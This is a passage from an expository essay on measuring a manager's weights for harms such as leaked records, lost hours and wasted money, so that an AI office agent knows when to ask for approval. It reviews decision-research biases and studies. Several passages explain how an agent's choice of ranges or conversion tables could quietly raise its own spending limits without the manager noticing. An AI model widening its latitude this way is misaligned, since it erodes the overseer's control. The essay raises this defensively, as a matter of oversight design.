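They did find what they call an asymmetry bias, which arises when people weight groups first and then divide each group's weight among its members. Suppose one group has two harms and another has five, and all seven matter equally. The second group should get 2.5 times the weight of the first, but people tend not to adjust for the number of members. In 71% of 103 sets of weights from unevenly divided lists, the average member of the smallest group received more weight than the average member of the largest. In about a third of the sets, the smallest and largest groups had roughly equal total weights.

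Nobody knows the true weights in these cases, so some participants may have cared equally about the two groups. Marttunen and colleagues also looked at 20 sets of weights in which the most important single objective was not in the group with the highest weight. In 17 of them, it was in the group with the fewest objectives. This adds little evidence, because an objective in a group with a lower weight can hardly be the most important unless it shares that weight with few others.

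The splitting bias tends to increase a harm's total weight when a flat list describes it in detail, while the asymmetry bias tends to give each part of a detailed harm too little weight in a grouped list. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend grouping as a remedy for both the splitting and the equalizing bias, and the experiment by Rezaei and colleagues supports them on the equalizing bias. Evidence from practice suggests that grouping works best when the groups are of similar size.

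Long lists can also give minor attributes too much combined weight. The highest weight averaged 0.40 on lists of up to five attributes and 0.18 on lists of more than 15. Some decline is unavoidable, because the weights must sum to 1. But in three cases with 17 to 27 attributes, the five to eight least important ones together weighed as much as the most important one. An agent using such a list could treat a handful of minor nuisances as together equal to a major leak. Marttunen and colleagues advise analysts to look for ways to simplify any list of more than 15 attributes.

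The office agent has only a few harms to consider, so it can keep them in one list and describe each in similar detail. It can then check the resulting weights by comparing one harm with the other two combined. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 imply that exposing all 1,000 records is as bad as losing both 40 hours and $2,000, while weights of 0.417, 0.317 and 0.267 imply that the leak is clearly less bad. If the manager disagrees with what the weights imply, the list has probably affected them.

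### Why a weight must grow with its range

The list also needs a range for each risk. Suppose the firm gives the agent a company card with a higher limit, and the most it could misspend rises from $2,000 to $10,000. The manager still thinks an hour of lost work is as bad as $75 misspent. The weight on money now covers a loss five times as large, so under the range principle it has to become five times as large before the agent rescales the weights to sum to 1.

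The weight on money goes from 0.2 to 1.0, while records stay at 0.5 and hours at 0.3. The weights now sum to 1.8, and dividing each by 1.8 gives about 0.28 for records, 0.17 for hours and 0.56 for money. An hour is still worth $75 and a record $5.

Rescaling also divides every score by 1.8, so the approval threshold again has to change with the weights, from 0.10 to about 0.056. For example, a non-refundable $1,200 purchase, which the agent cautiously scores as if all the money were wasted, scored 0.12 on the old scale and needed approval. With the new weights it scores about 0.067, which needs approval under the new threshold but would not under the old one.

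The manager may also see no reason to change the weights, since the firm's priorities haven't changed. But if the weights stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with the wider range, an hour of lost work becomes worth $375 and an exposed record $25. The $1,200 purchase scores 0.024 and no longer needs approval under either threshold. With the threshold still at 0.10, the agent could waste up to $5,000 without asking, up from $1,000.

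### How far people adjust

Experiments suggest that many managers would make this mistake. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) varied the ranges and found that people changed their weights too little under both methods of measuring them. The error was smaller when the researchers inferred the weights by regression than when people stated the ratios directly.

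Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods of weighting attributes in two experiments. When people rated importance directly, their weights did not change with the range. Swing weights and weights from trade-off questions did change, but less than they should have. Trade-off questions ask how much of one harm would be exactly as bad as a stated amount of another. They also gave more weight to the most important attribute than the other two methods did.

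Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, compares such results on an index that von Nitzsch and Weber devised. The index is 0 if a person doesn't adjust the weight at all and 1 if they adjust it fully. It measures the adjustment in odds, meaning the weight divided by the combined weight of everything else:

index = (stated odds − old odds) / (correct odds − old odds)

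In the office, the odds for money start at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and should rise to 0.556/0.444, or 1.25. The table applies the index's published values to the manager, assuming that records and hours keep their ratio of five to three.

| How fully the manager adjusts | Index | Weight on money | Implied value of a lost hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 0.20 | $375 |
| Direct ratings (Fischer) | 0.12 | 0.27 | $253 |
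| Average result (von Nitzsch and Weber) | 0.34 | 0.37 | $159 |
| Swing weights (Fischer) | 0.62 | 0.47 | $108 |
| Trade-off questions (Fischer) | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.47 to 0.51 | $107 to $91 |
| Fully | 1 | 0.56 | $75 |

Even with the best of these methods, an hour would appear to be worth about a fifth more after the firm changed the card limit. With direct ratings, its apparent value would more than triple. The methods that did best against the equalizing bias can't be relied on to avoid this problem either, since Marttunen and colleagues note that comparisons in the analytic hierarchy process usually leave out the ranges.

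One explanation is that people answer a different question from the one the analyst has in mind. Monat quotes Stewart and Ely's suggestion that the stated weights express general attitudes towards the attributes rather than specific trade-offs. People may also be embarrassed to give some risks a low weight. Few engineers would want to write that safety hardly matters in choosing between bridge designs, even if all the designs far exceed the standard. A manager may be just as reluctant to enter a weight of 0.01 for customer privacy, even if the agent can reach only ten records.

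### Fixed scales

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt class range insensitivity as hard to correct, along with the splitting and equalizing biases. Several remedies exist, but there is less evidence that they work than that the bias exists. In *Cognitive Biases and Mitigation Strategies within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (2026), Sun still describes the empirical evidence on how biases arise within such methods as limited.

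Monat's remedy is to keep the ranges fixed. A local scale runs from the worst to the best of the options being compared, while a global scale runs between fixed points that the person would call terrible and excellent. In Monat's example, three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and the buyer gives price a weight of 0.7. On a local scale, the cheapest car scores 10 for price and the most expensive scores 0, so a $200 difference makes the cheapest car win even though it is worse in every other respect. The cheapest car would still win if the buyer adjusted the weight on price with an index of 0.62. On a global scale from $12,000 to $20,000, the three prices score between 4.9 and 5.1, and the best car wins.

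In an experiment with similar cars, 42 graduate students and staff used both approaches. All of them ranked the cars as Monat expected when using global scales and direct importance ratings, but six put the cheapest car above the middle one when using local scales and swing weights. The difference was larger in an experiment with televisions, where 23% departed from the expected ranking under swing weights and none did under global scales. There was little difference in an experiment with electric guitars, where few people gave price a high weight.

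These results favour global scales less strongly than they seem to. Monat chose cases in which the prices were almost equal, because local scales are most likely to fail there. The expected ranking was also partly Monat's own judgment. The cheapest car cost $100 less than the middle one, got one less mile per gallon and scored one point lower for style, so a buyer could reasonably have preferred to save the $100.

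A global scale also shifts the difficulty to choosing the end points. The prices that Monat's participants called very poor for a family car ranged from $22,000 to $60,000. If two buyers both called $18,000 excellent and gave price the same importance, but one called $22,000 very poor and the other $60,000, a dollar would count more than ten times as much for the first buyer. Their weights are meaningful only if each buyer had those end points in mind when rating importance. Monat believes that people do have such ranges in mind, but says this still needs testing. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an "intuitive range" were no better than others, but Monat replies that they had not asked people for global end points. Morton and Fasolo regard direct questions about importance as meaningless and refuse to answer them.

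An agent can keep the fixed scale but replace the importance ratings with a swing or trade-off question about the scale's end points. This counts the range only once, despite Monat's worry about double counting, as long as the question and the score use the same end points. The weight then gives the value of the whole swing, and the score gives the fraction of that swing that an action uses up.

The main drawback is that the scales must be wide enough to include harms the manager rarely sees. On a $10,000 scale, most purchases fall in the bottom tenth, and the manager has to judge a loss far outside normal experience. The assumption that harm rises in a straight line is also harder to defend over a wider range. The first wasted $2,000 may only be an irritation, but by the fifth the firm may be unable to pay a supplier.

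### Making the range visible

If the ranges do change, the agent should at least make them hard to overlook. Stating them explicitly reduces the bias, according to Marttunen and colleagues' review. The end points should be concrete, such as "All 1,000 customers' addresses and order histories are open to anyone with the link" rather than "high privacy impact", so that the manager has something to judge. They should also describe the harm itself rather than a stand-in for it. In a pollution-control experiment cited in the same review, people gave too much weight to the level of emissions compared with the illness the emissions caused. In the office, "folders with loose permissions" would be a similar stand-in for exposed records.

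This remedy takes some drafting time, and a vivid description can itself influence the answer. It may also work less well for familiar units. Monat describes six experiments by Beattie and Baron, five of which found no response to the range. In the sixth, people did respond, but its scales were invented scores for leadership and interpersonal skills that nobody could relate to past experience, so they had only the stated range to go by. A manager who has spent years approving invoices may already have an idea of what counts as a large sum and hardly notice the range on the form.

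The agent can find out by asking for the weight on money twice, once with a worst case of $2,000 and once with a worst case of $10,000. If the answers are 0.20 and 0.37, they imply that an hour is worth $75 in the first case and $159 in the second. The agent then knows that the manager adjusted the weight too little for the change in range, but not which dollar figure the manager would defend. This method doubles the number of questions, and a manager who remembers the first weight may repeat it to seem consistent, even though the weight should rise with the range.

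Checking the implied exchange rate usually takes less effort. The agent tells the manager that the weights make a lost hour as bad as losing $375 and asks whether that is right. Anyone who knows what the staff earn can probably see the problem at once. In a wind-farm case that Marttunen and colleagues describe, one stakeholder gave a one-point change in public acceptance, on a ten-point scale, seven times the weight of a €117 million difference in investment costs. That made a single point worth about €800 million, and the stakeholder might have reconsidered after seeing the figure.

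The check needs a separate comparison for every harm after the first, so a list of 15 harms needs 14 comparisons. It is also less useful when people have no sense of the rate themselves. A manager may recognize that $375 is too much for an hour but have no idea whether $25 is too much for a customer record. The manager may then accept the suggested figure, which can act as an anchor.

For the office agent, fixed end points and an exchange-rate check seem the best combination, with a second range for any harm whose rate the manager can't judge. Asking every question twice would be hard to justify with only three harms and a modest budget.

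### Who sets the ranges

*Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* (Steele et al., 2009) points out that, if the weights stay constant, the final ranking of the options depends on the choice of scoring scales. People's weights do stay nearly constant in many of these experiments, so an agent that chooses the scales largely chooses the exchange rates between risks.

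The approval threshold shows how this works. If money is the only harm at stake, the largest expected loss the agent can risk without asking is

limit = threshold × range / weight

With a threshold of 0.10 and a weight of 0.2, the limit is always half the range. A range of $2,000 gives a limit of $1,000, and a range of $50,000 gives a limit of $25,000. The manager could give sincere and consistent weights each time and never learn that the agent had become free to spend more. A range that is too narrow makes the limit too low. If the agent sets the range for records at ten and the manager leaves the weight at 0.5, the agent must ask whenever it expects to expose more than two records.

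The agent can bias the answers without intending to. For example, it may take the range for money from the card limit because that is the obvious number to use. It is safest for the manager, or someone else at the firm, to approve the list of risks and the end points of each range before the agent asks for weights, and for the agent to record any later change.

The agent can also take the ranges out of its scoring. Once the manager has confirmed that a record is worth $5 and an hour $75, the agent can add up expected harm in dollars and ask for approval above $1,000. The archive move, at $1,050, still needs approval. A higher card limit then doesn't change the scoring, so the agent doesn't have to ask for the weights again. It does have to ask when a new kind of harm is added to the list, because it can't calculate from the old answers how many lost hours are as bad as, for example, a rude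 letter to the firm's largest client.

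## Choosing the form of the question

Once the manager has approved the list and the ranges, the agent can ask for the weights. It can ask the manager to rate the harms, balance one against another, choose between two mishaps or write instructions, or it can look at the manager's past decisions. In experiments, different forms often produce different weights. If the manager had stable weights and reported them perfectly, every form would give 0.5 for records, 0.3 for hours and 0.2 for money.

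To compare the results, the agent can score the archive move in dollars and check the score against the manager's $1,000 limit. With the weights above, the move scores $1,050, so it needs approval.

### Ratings and swings

Direct rating is the quickest form. The agent writes: "Give each of these harms a number to show how much weight it should have: exposed customer records, lost hours of work, misspent money." If the manager answers 10, 6 and 4, the agent divides each number by their sum, 20, and gets 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The question includes no amounts, which probably explains why Fischer found that such ratings don't depend on the range of possible amounts.

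SMART adds a starting point for the ratings. The manager first ranks the harms by how much it matters to improve each one from its worst level to its best, then gives the lowest-ranked harm 10 points and rates the others upwards from there. Ratings of 10 for money, 15 for hours and 25 for records give the same weights as before.

Swing weighting starts with every harm at its worst level. The agent writes: "Suppose a bad month has exposed all 1,000 customer records, cost 40 hours of work and wasted $2,000. If you could completely undo only one of these, which would it be? Give that 100 points. Which would you undo next, and how many points is that worth compared with the first?" The manager gives records 100, hours 60 and money 40, and the agent divides each score by the total of 200 to get weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

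The starting number can change the weights. Pöyhönen found that people tend to move up or down from it in nearly even steps. A manager who does this might give money, hours and records 10, 20 and 40 points in SMART, which makes a record worth $8 and an hour $100. In swing weighting, the same manager might give them 80, 90 and 100, which makes a record worth $2.50 and an hour about $56. The ranking is the same, but the archive move comes to $1,360 with the SMART answers and about $810 with the swing answers, so the agent would ask only if it used the SMART answers.

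### Trade-off questions

A trade-off question asks for an amount of harm instead of points. The agent writes: "Mistake A takes up 40 hours of staff time and exposes no records. Mistake B takes up no staff time but exposes some customer records. How many records would B have to expose to be exactly as bad as A?"

Suppose the manager answers 600. Forty hours is the whole range for lost work and 600 records is 0.6 of the range for records, so the weight on hours is 0.6 times the weight on records. The agent then asks how many exposed records would be as bad as wasting $2,000, and the manager answers 400. The weight on money is therefore 0.4 times the weight on records. Because the three weights must sum to 1,

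w₁ × (1 + 0.6 + 0.4) = 1

and the weight on records, w₁, is 0.5. With n harms, the agent needs n − 1 such answers.

The agent has to know which harm matters more before it asks. If it asked how many lost hours would be as bad as exposing all 1,000 records, the consistent answer would be about 67, which is outside the 40-hour range. The calculation also depends on how badness rises along each scale. If the badness of a leak grows with the square root of its size, a 600-record leak is about 0.77 times as bad as a 1,000-record leak, instead of 0.6 times, and the same two answers give weights of roughly 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26.

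The agent can check whether the answers are consistent by asking one more question. The manager's earlier answers imply that wasting $2,000 is as bad as losing about 27 hours. If the agent asks directly how many lost hours would be as bad as wasting $2,000 and the manager says 15, at least one of the three answers needs to be rechecked.

### Five methods for the same decision

In *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997), 407 people, mostly students, each named three jobs or careers they might realistically take and picked two to five attributes, such as salary, to judge them by. They then weighted the attributes in random order by five methods: direct rating, SMART, swing weighting, trade-off questions and the analytic hierarchy process (AHP). In the AHP, people say which of two attributes is more important and how much more, on a scale from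 1 ("equally important") to 9 ("extremely more important").

All five methods put the same job first for 69% of the participants and ranked all three in the same order for 56%. This is fairly reassuring for someone choosing a job, but an agent needs more than a ranking because its approval threshold depends on the size of the weights.

The weights differed most in the AHP. On average, direct rating, swing weighting and trade-off questions gave the most important attribute about 1.2 to 1.6 times the weight of the second. The ratio was about 1.5 to 1.8 with SMART and close to 4 with the AHP. For some participants, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen changed the numbers behind the AHP's verbal scale, so that "strongly more important" stood for 2.33 instead of 5. These participants used the phrase about as often as the others did, and their ratios fell to between 2.2 and 2.4, so the conversion table had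 largely determined the weights. If a manager told the office agent that leaks were "strongly more important" than lost time, and these were the only two harms, leaks would get a weight of 0.83 under the original table and 0.70 under the new one. An agent that converts its overseers' words to numbers therefore determines part of the answer through its choice of table.

Round numbers were common too. In swing weighting, 62% of the participants used only multiples of ten, and in SMART 44% did.

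Trade-off questions don't ask people to assign points, but people find them hard. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen measured how far each person's trade-off answers contradicted one another, on an index from 0 to 1. The average rose from 0.15 with three attributes to 0.29 with five. Only 36 of 373 people were perfectly consistent, and all of them had made every attribute equally important. Another 35 gave answers implying that some attribute had no weight, for example by treating the highest salary as no better than the lowest. The task may have been unusually difficult, since it required people to imagine a continuous scale for things like job security, which are harder to count than records, hours or dollars.

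Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen conclude that practitioners can choose whichever method they like, as long as they watch for these habits and use more than one method. That advice seems too permissive for the AHP, whose ratios depended heavily on the conversion table, and for direct rating, given Fischer's results on ranges. The manager may not notice the problem either, since the participants were about equally satisfied with the final scores from every method.

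### Choices between two mishaps

Many people find it easier to choose between two outcomes than to name a figure. The agent might ask, "Which would be worse, exposing 500 customer records or losing 40 hours of work?" If the manager picks the lost hours, the weight on hours is more than 0.5 times the weight on records. The agent then raises the leak to 750 records, and the manager says the leak is worse. The manager says the same at 625 records, so the ratio is between 0.5 and 0.625.

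Three similar choices about wasting $2,000 might narrow the weight on money to between 0.375 and 0.5 times the weight on records. After six choices, the expected harm of the archive move could still be from $780 to $1,140. Two trade-off questions would have given a single figure, though perhaps a less reliable one.

Choices also tend to favour whichever harm people consider most important. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) compared choice with matching, in which people fill in a missing value to make two options equally good, as in a trade-off question. The most important attribute counted for more in choice than in matching, which psychologists call the prominence effect. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* (Fischer and Hawkins, 1993) found that judgments of how strongly people preferred an option behaved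 like choices, judgments of what it was worth in money behaved like matching, and rating scales fell in between. One explanation, proposed in *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences*, is that people give the most important attribute more weight when they are trying to tell options apart than when they are trying to make them equal.

Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022), in *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, measured the effect by asking people to choose between options they had already judged equally attractive. In one scenario, a cancer treatment cost a million Swedish kronor per patient and killed 1% of those treated, while another killed nobody. Participants filled in the price at which the safer treatment would be just as attractive. Later in the survey, they chose between the two treatments, with the safer one at the price they had named. People who are indifferent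 should split about evenly. Across this scenario and a similar one about back surgery, members of the Swedish public chose the safer treatment 92% of the time, and international experts on health-care priorities 84%.

Persson and colleagues calculated these figures after excluding anyone who priced the safer treatment no higher than the riskier one, which left 660 of 1,217 members of the public in the cancer scenario. The safer treatment also carried no risk of the complication, and the researchers expect a weaker effect if people compare, say, a 1% risk with a 2% risk. The office agent could likewise avoid offering an option with zero exposed records. It could ask whether exposing 600 records is worse than exposing 100 and losing 40 hours, instead of comparing 500 exposed records with none.

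If a manager had judged 40 hours and 600 records equally bad and then had to choose between them, the leak would probably seem worse. Suppose the manager's choices imply a value of $7.50 per record instead of the $5 implied by the trade-off answers. The estimated harm from an action expected to expose 150 records and do no other harm would then rise from $750 to $1,125, and the agent would have to ask. The higher figure may not be the distorted one. Persson and colleagues think people choose the safer option partly because it is easier to defend, and a manager may have to defend a leak to customers.

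### Written instructions

An overseer can also tell the agent what to do in words. The agent writes: "Describe in your own words how I should weigh leaks, lost time and wasted money when I act for you." The manager replies that it should be very careful with customer data and not waste people's time. The agent can't calculate weights from this reply, because it fits both a manager who values a record at $3 and an hour at $70 and one who values them at $30 and $150. The archive move comes to $960 for the first manager and $2,300 for the second.

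*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested whether people convey their preferences to an AI agent better through instructions or through choices. Participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, knowing that their decisions could affect a cash bonus. Still able to refer to those choices, they wrote instructions for an agent that would choose among similar lotteries for them. Later they made 13 new choices themselves. For each person, Ellis and Huang gave one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 the earlier choices and another the instructions, and counted how many of the new choices each predicted.

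On average across 267 people, the copy given the choices predicted 74%, the copy given the instructions predicted 71%, and a copy given no information about the person predicted 65%. A standard economic model fitted to the same choices predicted 75%, about the same as the copy of Claude given those choices.

Two choices were enough to match the instructions if the pairs were hard, or if Ellis and Huang had designed them to expose departures from standard decision theory. Two easy choices, in which one lottery was plainly better or had a much higher average payout, raised the figure to only 68%. The office agent would probably waste the manager's time by asking a question whose answer it could have guessed.

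People's instructions did worse mainly because they contained too little information. When Claude wrote the instructions from the same 13 choices, a copy that read them predicted 73% of the later choices, which was not statistically different from the accuracy of the copy given the choices themselves. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's.

Results varied widely around these averages. Choices worked better for 46% of the participants and instructions for 28%, while the two did equally well for 27%. Choices had the biggest advantage among people who departed from standard decision theory. Under that theory, someone who prefers a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one should also prefer a 25% chance of the smaller prize to a 20% chance of the larger, since both chances have shrunk by the same factor, but many people switch to the larger prize.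 Ellis and Huang looked for up to four departures of this general kind in each person. Among people with none, choices and instructions did about equally well. Each departure lowered the accuracy of the instructions by 4.1 points and that of the choices by 2.6. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who depart from the theory have more complicated preferences, which are easier to act on than to describe.

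Participants also decided which source an agent would use for part of their possible bonus. Among those for whom one source did better, 56% picked it, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Most had chosen the source they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was misjudging how well each source worked. An agent therefore shouldn't assume that the form its overseer likes best is the most accurate. It can test which form better predicts a few later decisions.

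When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, the main results were similar. But when the instructions and examples pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. A manager who supplies both should therefore also say which takes priority.

The experiment somewhat favours choices, because it scored both sources on how well they predicted more choices of the same kind. If people give one feature of a lottery too much weight when they choose, an agent that copies this mistake scores better. The lotteries also involved only money, so the results are about attitudes to risk and don't show how well people convey how bad leaks are compared with lost hours. The office agent could find out whether the manager needs a separate rule for rare disasters by offering a similar choice: "Which would be worse, certainly exposing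 20 records or a 2% chance of exposing all 1,000?"

### Past decisions

The manager has probably made many relevant decisions already, and the agent may find some of them in the firm's files without asking the manager anything. Suppose the manager once paid a contractor $600 to save the staff ten hours, and another time turned down a similar offer at $900. An hour then seems to be worth between $60 and $90, so the weight on hours is between 1.2 and 1.8 times the weight on money. With each record valued at $5, the archive move comes to between $900 and $1,200. But if the firm has never had a leak or paid to prevent one, the files may contain nothing about the value of a record.

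Rethink Priorities prefers to learn people's attitudes to risk from their actual behaviour rather than from hypothetical choices. Past decisions can be very similar to the ones the agent will make, and direct observation doesn't depend on memory. Hypothetical lotteries did badly in its review of the evidence. Holt and Laury found that people avoided risk more when the payoffs were real. Even which people appeared most cautious depended on the method used.

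The review is more favourable to simple self-reports. Dohmen and colleagues surveyed 22,000 Germans and found that asking people how willing they were to take risks gave a fairly reliable estimate of their general attitude. Rethink Priorities proposes using a similar question, answered from 0 to 10, to sort users into five classes. An AI travel agent might then get someone who answered 0 or 1 to the airport six hours before an international flight, and someone who answered 9 or 10 there one hour before. The agent could then adjust for each area of life, since a person who leaves little time at airports may be cautious with a pension.

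Ellis and Huang's results are compatible with this advice. Their participants could win real money, and the agent used lottery choices to predict other lottery choices. Rethink Priorities doubts that such choices reveal much about behaviour in other settings, and the experiment didn't test whether they do.

But past behaviour has its own biases. The agent can see that the manager paid $600 but may not know what else was on offer. If only one contractor was free that week, the fee may mostly reflect a deadline. The agent may also infer that the manager rejected options they never looked at. People usually demand more to sell something than they would pay to buy it, so records of purchases and sales can imply different values for the same thing. Asking the manager to recall old decisions adds further problems, because people remember surprising and bad experiences best and tend to describe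 themselves flatteringly.

The manager may also regret a past decision. Rethink Priorities points out that users may want an agent to do as they say, not as they do, and suggests that after observing a choice, the agent ask how satisfied the person was with it. The office agent could ask, "In May you paid $600 to save ten hours. Would you do it again?" The manager could answer in a few seconds and might mention the deadline.

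### What a forced choice hides

The Moral Machine, an online experiment developed at MIT, asked people whom a self-driving car should spare when it could not spare everyone. It collected about 40 million decisions from around the world. The results suggested that, among other preferences, people want cars to protect the young over the old, women over men and the rich over the poor.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, replied that the form of the question had produced this apparent taste for inequality. Participants had to pick who would die and could not say that the car should ignore the difference. Bigman and Gray instead asked whether cars should save children over elderly people, save elderly people over children, or treat their lives equally, and asked similar questions about other differences, such as gender. Equal treatment was the most common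 answer to every question except whether to save more people over fewer. In Endeavors' *Machine Morality*, Bigman called people who had been asked directly "much more, in my opinion, reasonable, moral, and nice".

The office agent could make the same mistake by asking, "Which would be worse, exposing your largest client's record or an ordinary customer's?" Suppose that out of 100 managers, 80 think the agent should treat every customer alike, 15 would protect the large client first, and 5 would protect the ordinary customer first. If the 80 have to choose, 60 of them might name the large client because they can picture the angry phone call. The agent would then count 75 managers in favour of the large client, although only 15 want it to protect that client first.

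When the agent asks its manager which of two harms is worse, it should also offer the answers "equally bad", "it depends" and "never risk either without asking me". If the manager says the two are equally bad, the agent learns the exact exchange rate between them, which is more than it would learn if the manager picked one. "It depends" suggests that the harms interact, and the last answer calls for a fixed rule instead of a weight.

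A drawback of the extra answers is that equal treatment is easy to endorse in general, and a manager in a hurry may tick "equally bad" just to finish the form. An agent that can't avoid putting one of two things at risk still needs to know which to protect. It can offer all the answers first, ask for a tie-breaker only if such a case could really arise, and record that the manager first chose to treat the two alike.

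### Simulated answers

A language model might misjudge the manager's preferences if it answered all these questions in the manager's place, though using one would be quick and cheap. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compares simulated audiences with the real participants in 29 studies, in which a total of 2,073 people had chosen between designs for apps, websites and other products. GPT-4.1's simulated audience had the same favourite as the real one in 53% of 78 tasks, and GPT-5.2's in 65%, though the difference between the models was not statistically significant. Giving the models detailed descriptions of the participants made no real difference. The simulated audiences were usually more evenly divided than the real ones, which made weak options look stronger than they were. When GPT-4.1 simulated one participant at a time, the results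 were even less like the real ones.

Findings about designs may not apply to risks, and newer models may predict people better. But even a good prediction is a poor substitute for the manager's own answer if the manager hasn't yet worked one out. A manager who answers the questions can object to what the weights imply and change them. If a model answers instead, nobody has made that judgment, and the agent would be acting on its own guess about when it needs permission. The agent can still use simulated answers to find confusing questions before the manager sees them.

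### Pairing the forms

The times in the table are rough estimates for three harms. For comparison, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's participants spent an average of 30 minutes on the whole experiment, including all five methods, and Ellis and Huang's spent 27 minutes.

| Form | Manager's time | Known bias | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 1 minute | Ignores ranges; numbers show little more than rank | For a first ranking of the harms |
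| Swing weighting | 3 minutes | Round numbers; adjusts too little to ranges | When there are several harms with clear worst cases |
| Trade-off questions | 5 minutes | Answers contradict one another; most important harm counts for less than in choices | When harms have natural units and the weights must be precise |
| Choices between pairs | 5 minutes | Most important harm counts for more than in trade-offs; ties and refusals stay hidden if the choice is forced | When the manager can't name a figure, or to learn attitudes to risk |
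| Past decisions | 1 minute to confirm | Unknown alternatives; deadlines and regrets; few cases of rare harms | When the files hold many similar decisions |
| Written instructions | 3 minutes | Leave out amounts and exceptions | For fixed rules and harms missing from the list |

One form of question is rarely enough, but a second helps only if it is likely to go wrong in a different way. Direct rating and swing weighting both encourage people to give round numbers that follow their ranking, so a manager could give similar answers to both without showing how much more one risk matters than another. Trade-off questions and choices are a better pair because the weights they give the most important harm differ in a known direction. Nobody has shown that the right weight lies between the two results, so the agent should keep both, as it did with the two slider answers.

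The archive move comes to $1,050 using the trade-off value of $5 per record and $1,100 using the $7.50 implied by the choices, so it needs approval either way. The action expected to expose 150 records comes to $750 or $1,125, so the agent should ask about it too.

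## Wording the harms

The agent has to describe the harms in words, whichever form of question it chooses. If a fault will make the staff lose 40 hours of work and a repair would cut that to 30, the agent can truthfully tell the manager either that the repair would save 10 hours or that the staff would still lose 30. Experiments on framing suggest that this choice of wording may change the manager's answer, though usually by much less than the most famous result implies.

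### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would certainly save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 chose between the same two programmes, described by the number of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In the first group, 72% chose the certain option, compared with 22% in the second.

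Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the felt size of an outcome grows with its square root. Saving 200 people then feels like 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 feels like 8.2, so the certain option seems better. When the same outcomes are described as deaths, losing 400 people feels like 20 and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 feels like 16.3, so the gamble seems less bad.

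Both programmes involve the same kind of harm, so the result is about attitudes to risk. It doesn't show how many lives people would trade for a sum of money. For the office agent, it is most relevant to questions such as whether exposing 20 records for certain is worse than a 2% chance of exposing all 1,000.

### The size of the effect

Later studies have mostly found the effect again, but smaller. The Many Labs project (*Investigating Variation in Replicability*) repeated 13 psychology experiments with 6,344 participants in 36 samples, and the disease problem was among the ten that held up consistently. Joe and Leif (2013) addressed the suspicion that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200". In *Exactly*, a post on the blog Data Colada, they added the word "exactly" and still found a strong effect.

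One failure came from an unusually realistic question. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, gave a version about COVID-19 restrictions to 1,000 Americans in autumn 2020. The share choosing the certain option differed by about five percentage points between the "saved" and "deaths" wordings, which was not statistically significant. The gap was about 20 points among respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID-19, so framing may not fade when people take a decision seriously, but that group was too small for a firm result. Gaines also compared 11 other estimates from the same year. None was as large as the original, but most were at least as large as the Many Labs estimate.

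*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) gives the broadest estimate, based on 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. In studies that showed each wording to a different group, the wording moved answers by an average of half a standard deviation (d = 0.50). Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, and many published results were only just statistically significant. When McDonald and colleagues corrected for this, the estimate fell to 0.22.

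In the original experiment, the gap between the two wordings was 50 percentage points, which a standard conversion puts at a d of about 1.2. The effect in the published literature is 0.50. If people would otherwise split evenly between two options, an effect of that size means roughly 61% choose a given option under one wording and 39% under the other, a gap of about 22 points. After the correction, the effect is 0.22, and the shares are about 55% and 45%, a gap of about 10 points.

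The effect doesn't seem to be limited to matters of life and death. It was 0.51 in scenarios with lives at risk and 0.43 in the others. The difference was not significant, but only 25 of the estimates came from scenarios without deaths. Students and other adults gave similar results. Most of the experiments used some version of the disease problem, though, so they provide less evidence about other kinds of question than their number suggests.

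Researchers disagree about whether effects of this size matter. May argues that framing does not undermine moral beliefs because it changes only a minority of judgments, and those only slightly. In *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (2019), McDonald, Yin and colleagues reply that May's estimates are too low, and that framing would be a problem for moral beliefs even if the estimates were right. For the office agent, a small shift matters only when an action scores close to the limit, as the archive move does. As with the splitting bias, the average doesn't show how far any one manager's answers would move.

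### Five choices of wording

The agent makes several wording choices besides the one between "saved" and "lost". Each row of the table gives two descriptions that can both be true of the same situation.

| Choice | One wording | The other wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harm caused or prevented | The staff will lose 30 of the 40 hours | The staff will keep 10 of the 40 hours |
| Acting or failing to act | I ran a clean-up that deleted the folder | I failed to protect the folder from a clean-up |
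| Percentage or count | 2% of customer records | 20 customer records |
| One event or a year's total | Six minutes lost each working day | 25 hours lost each year |
| Named victim or statistic | Maria Lopez's order history | One customer's order history |

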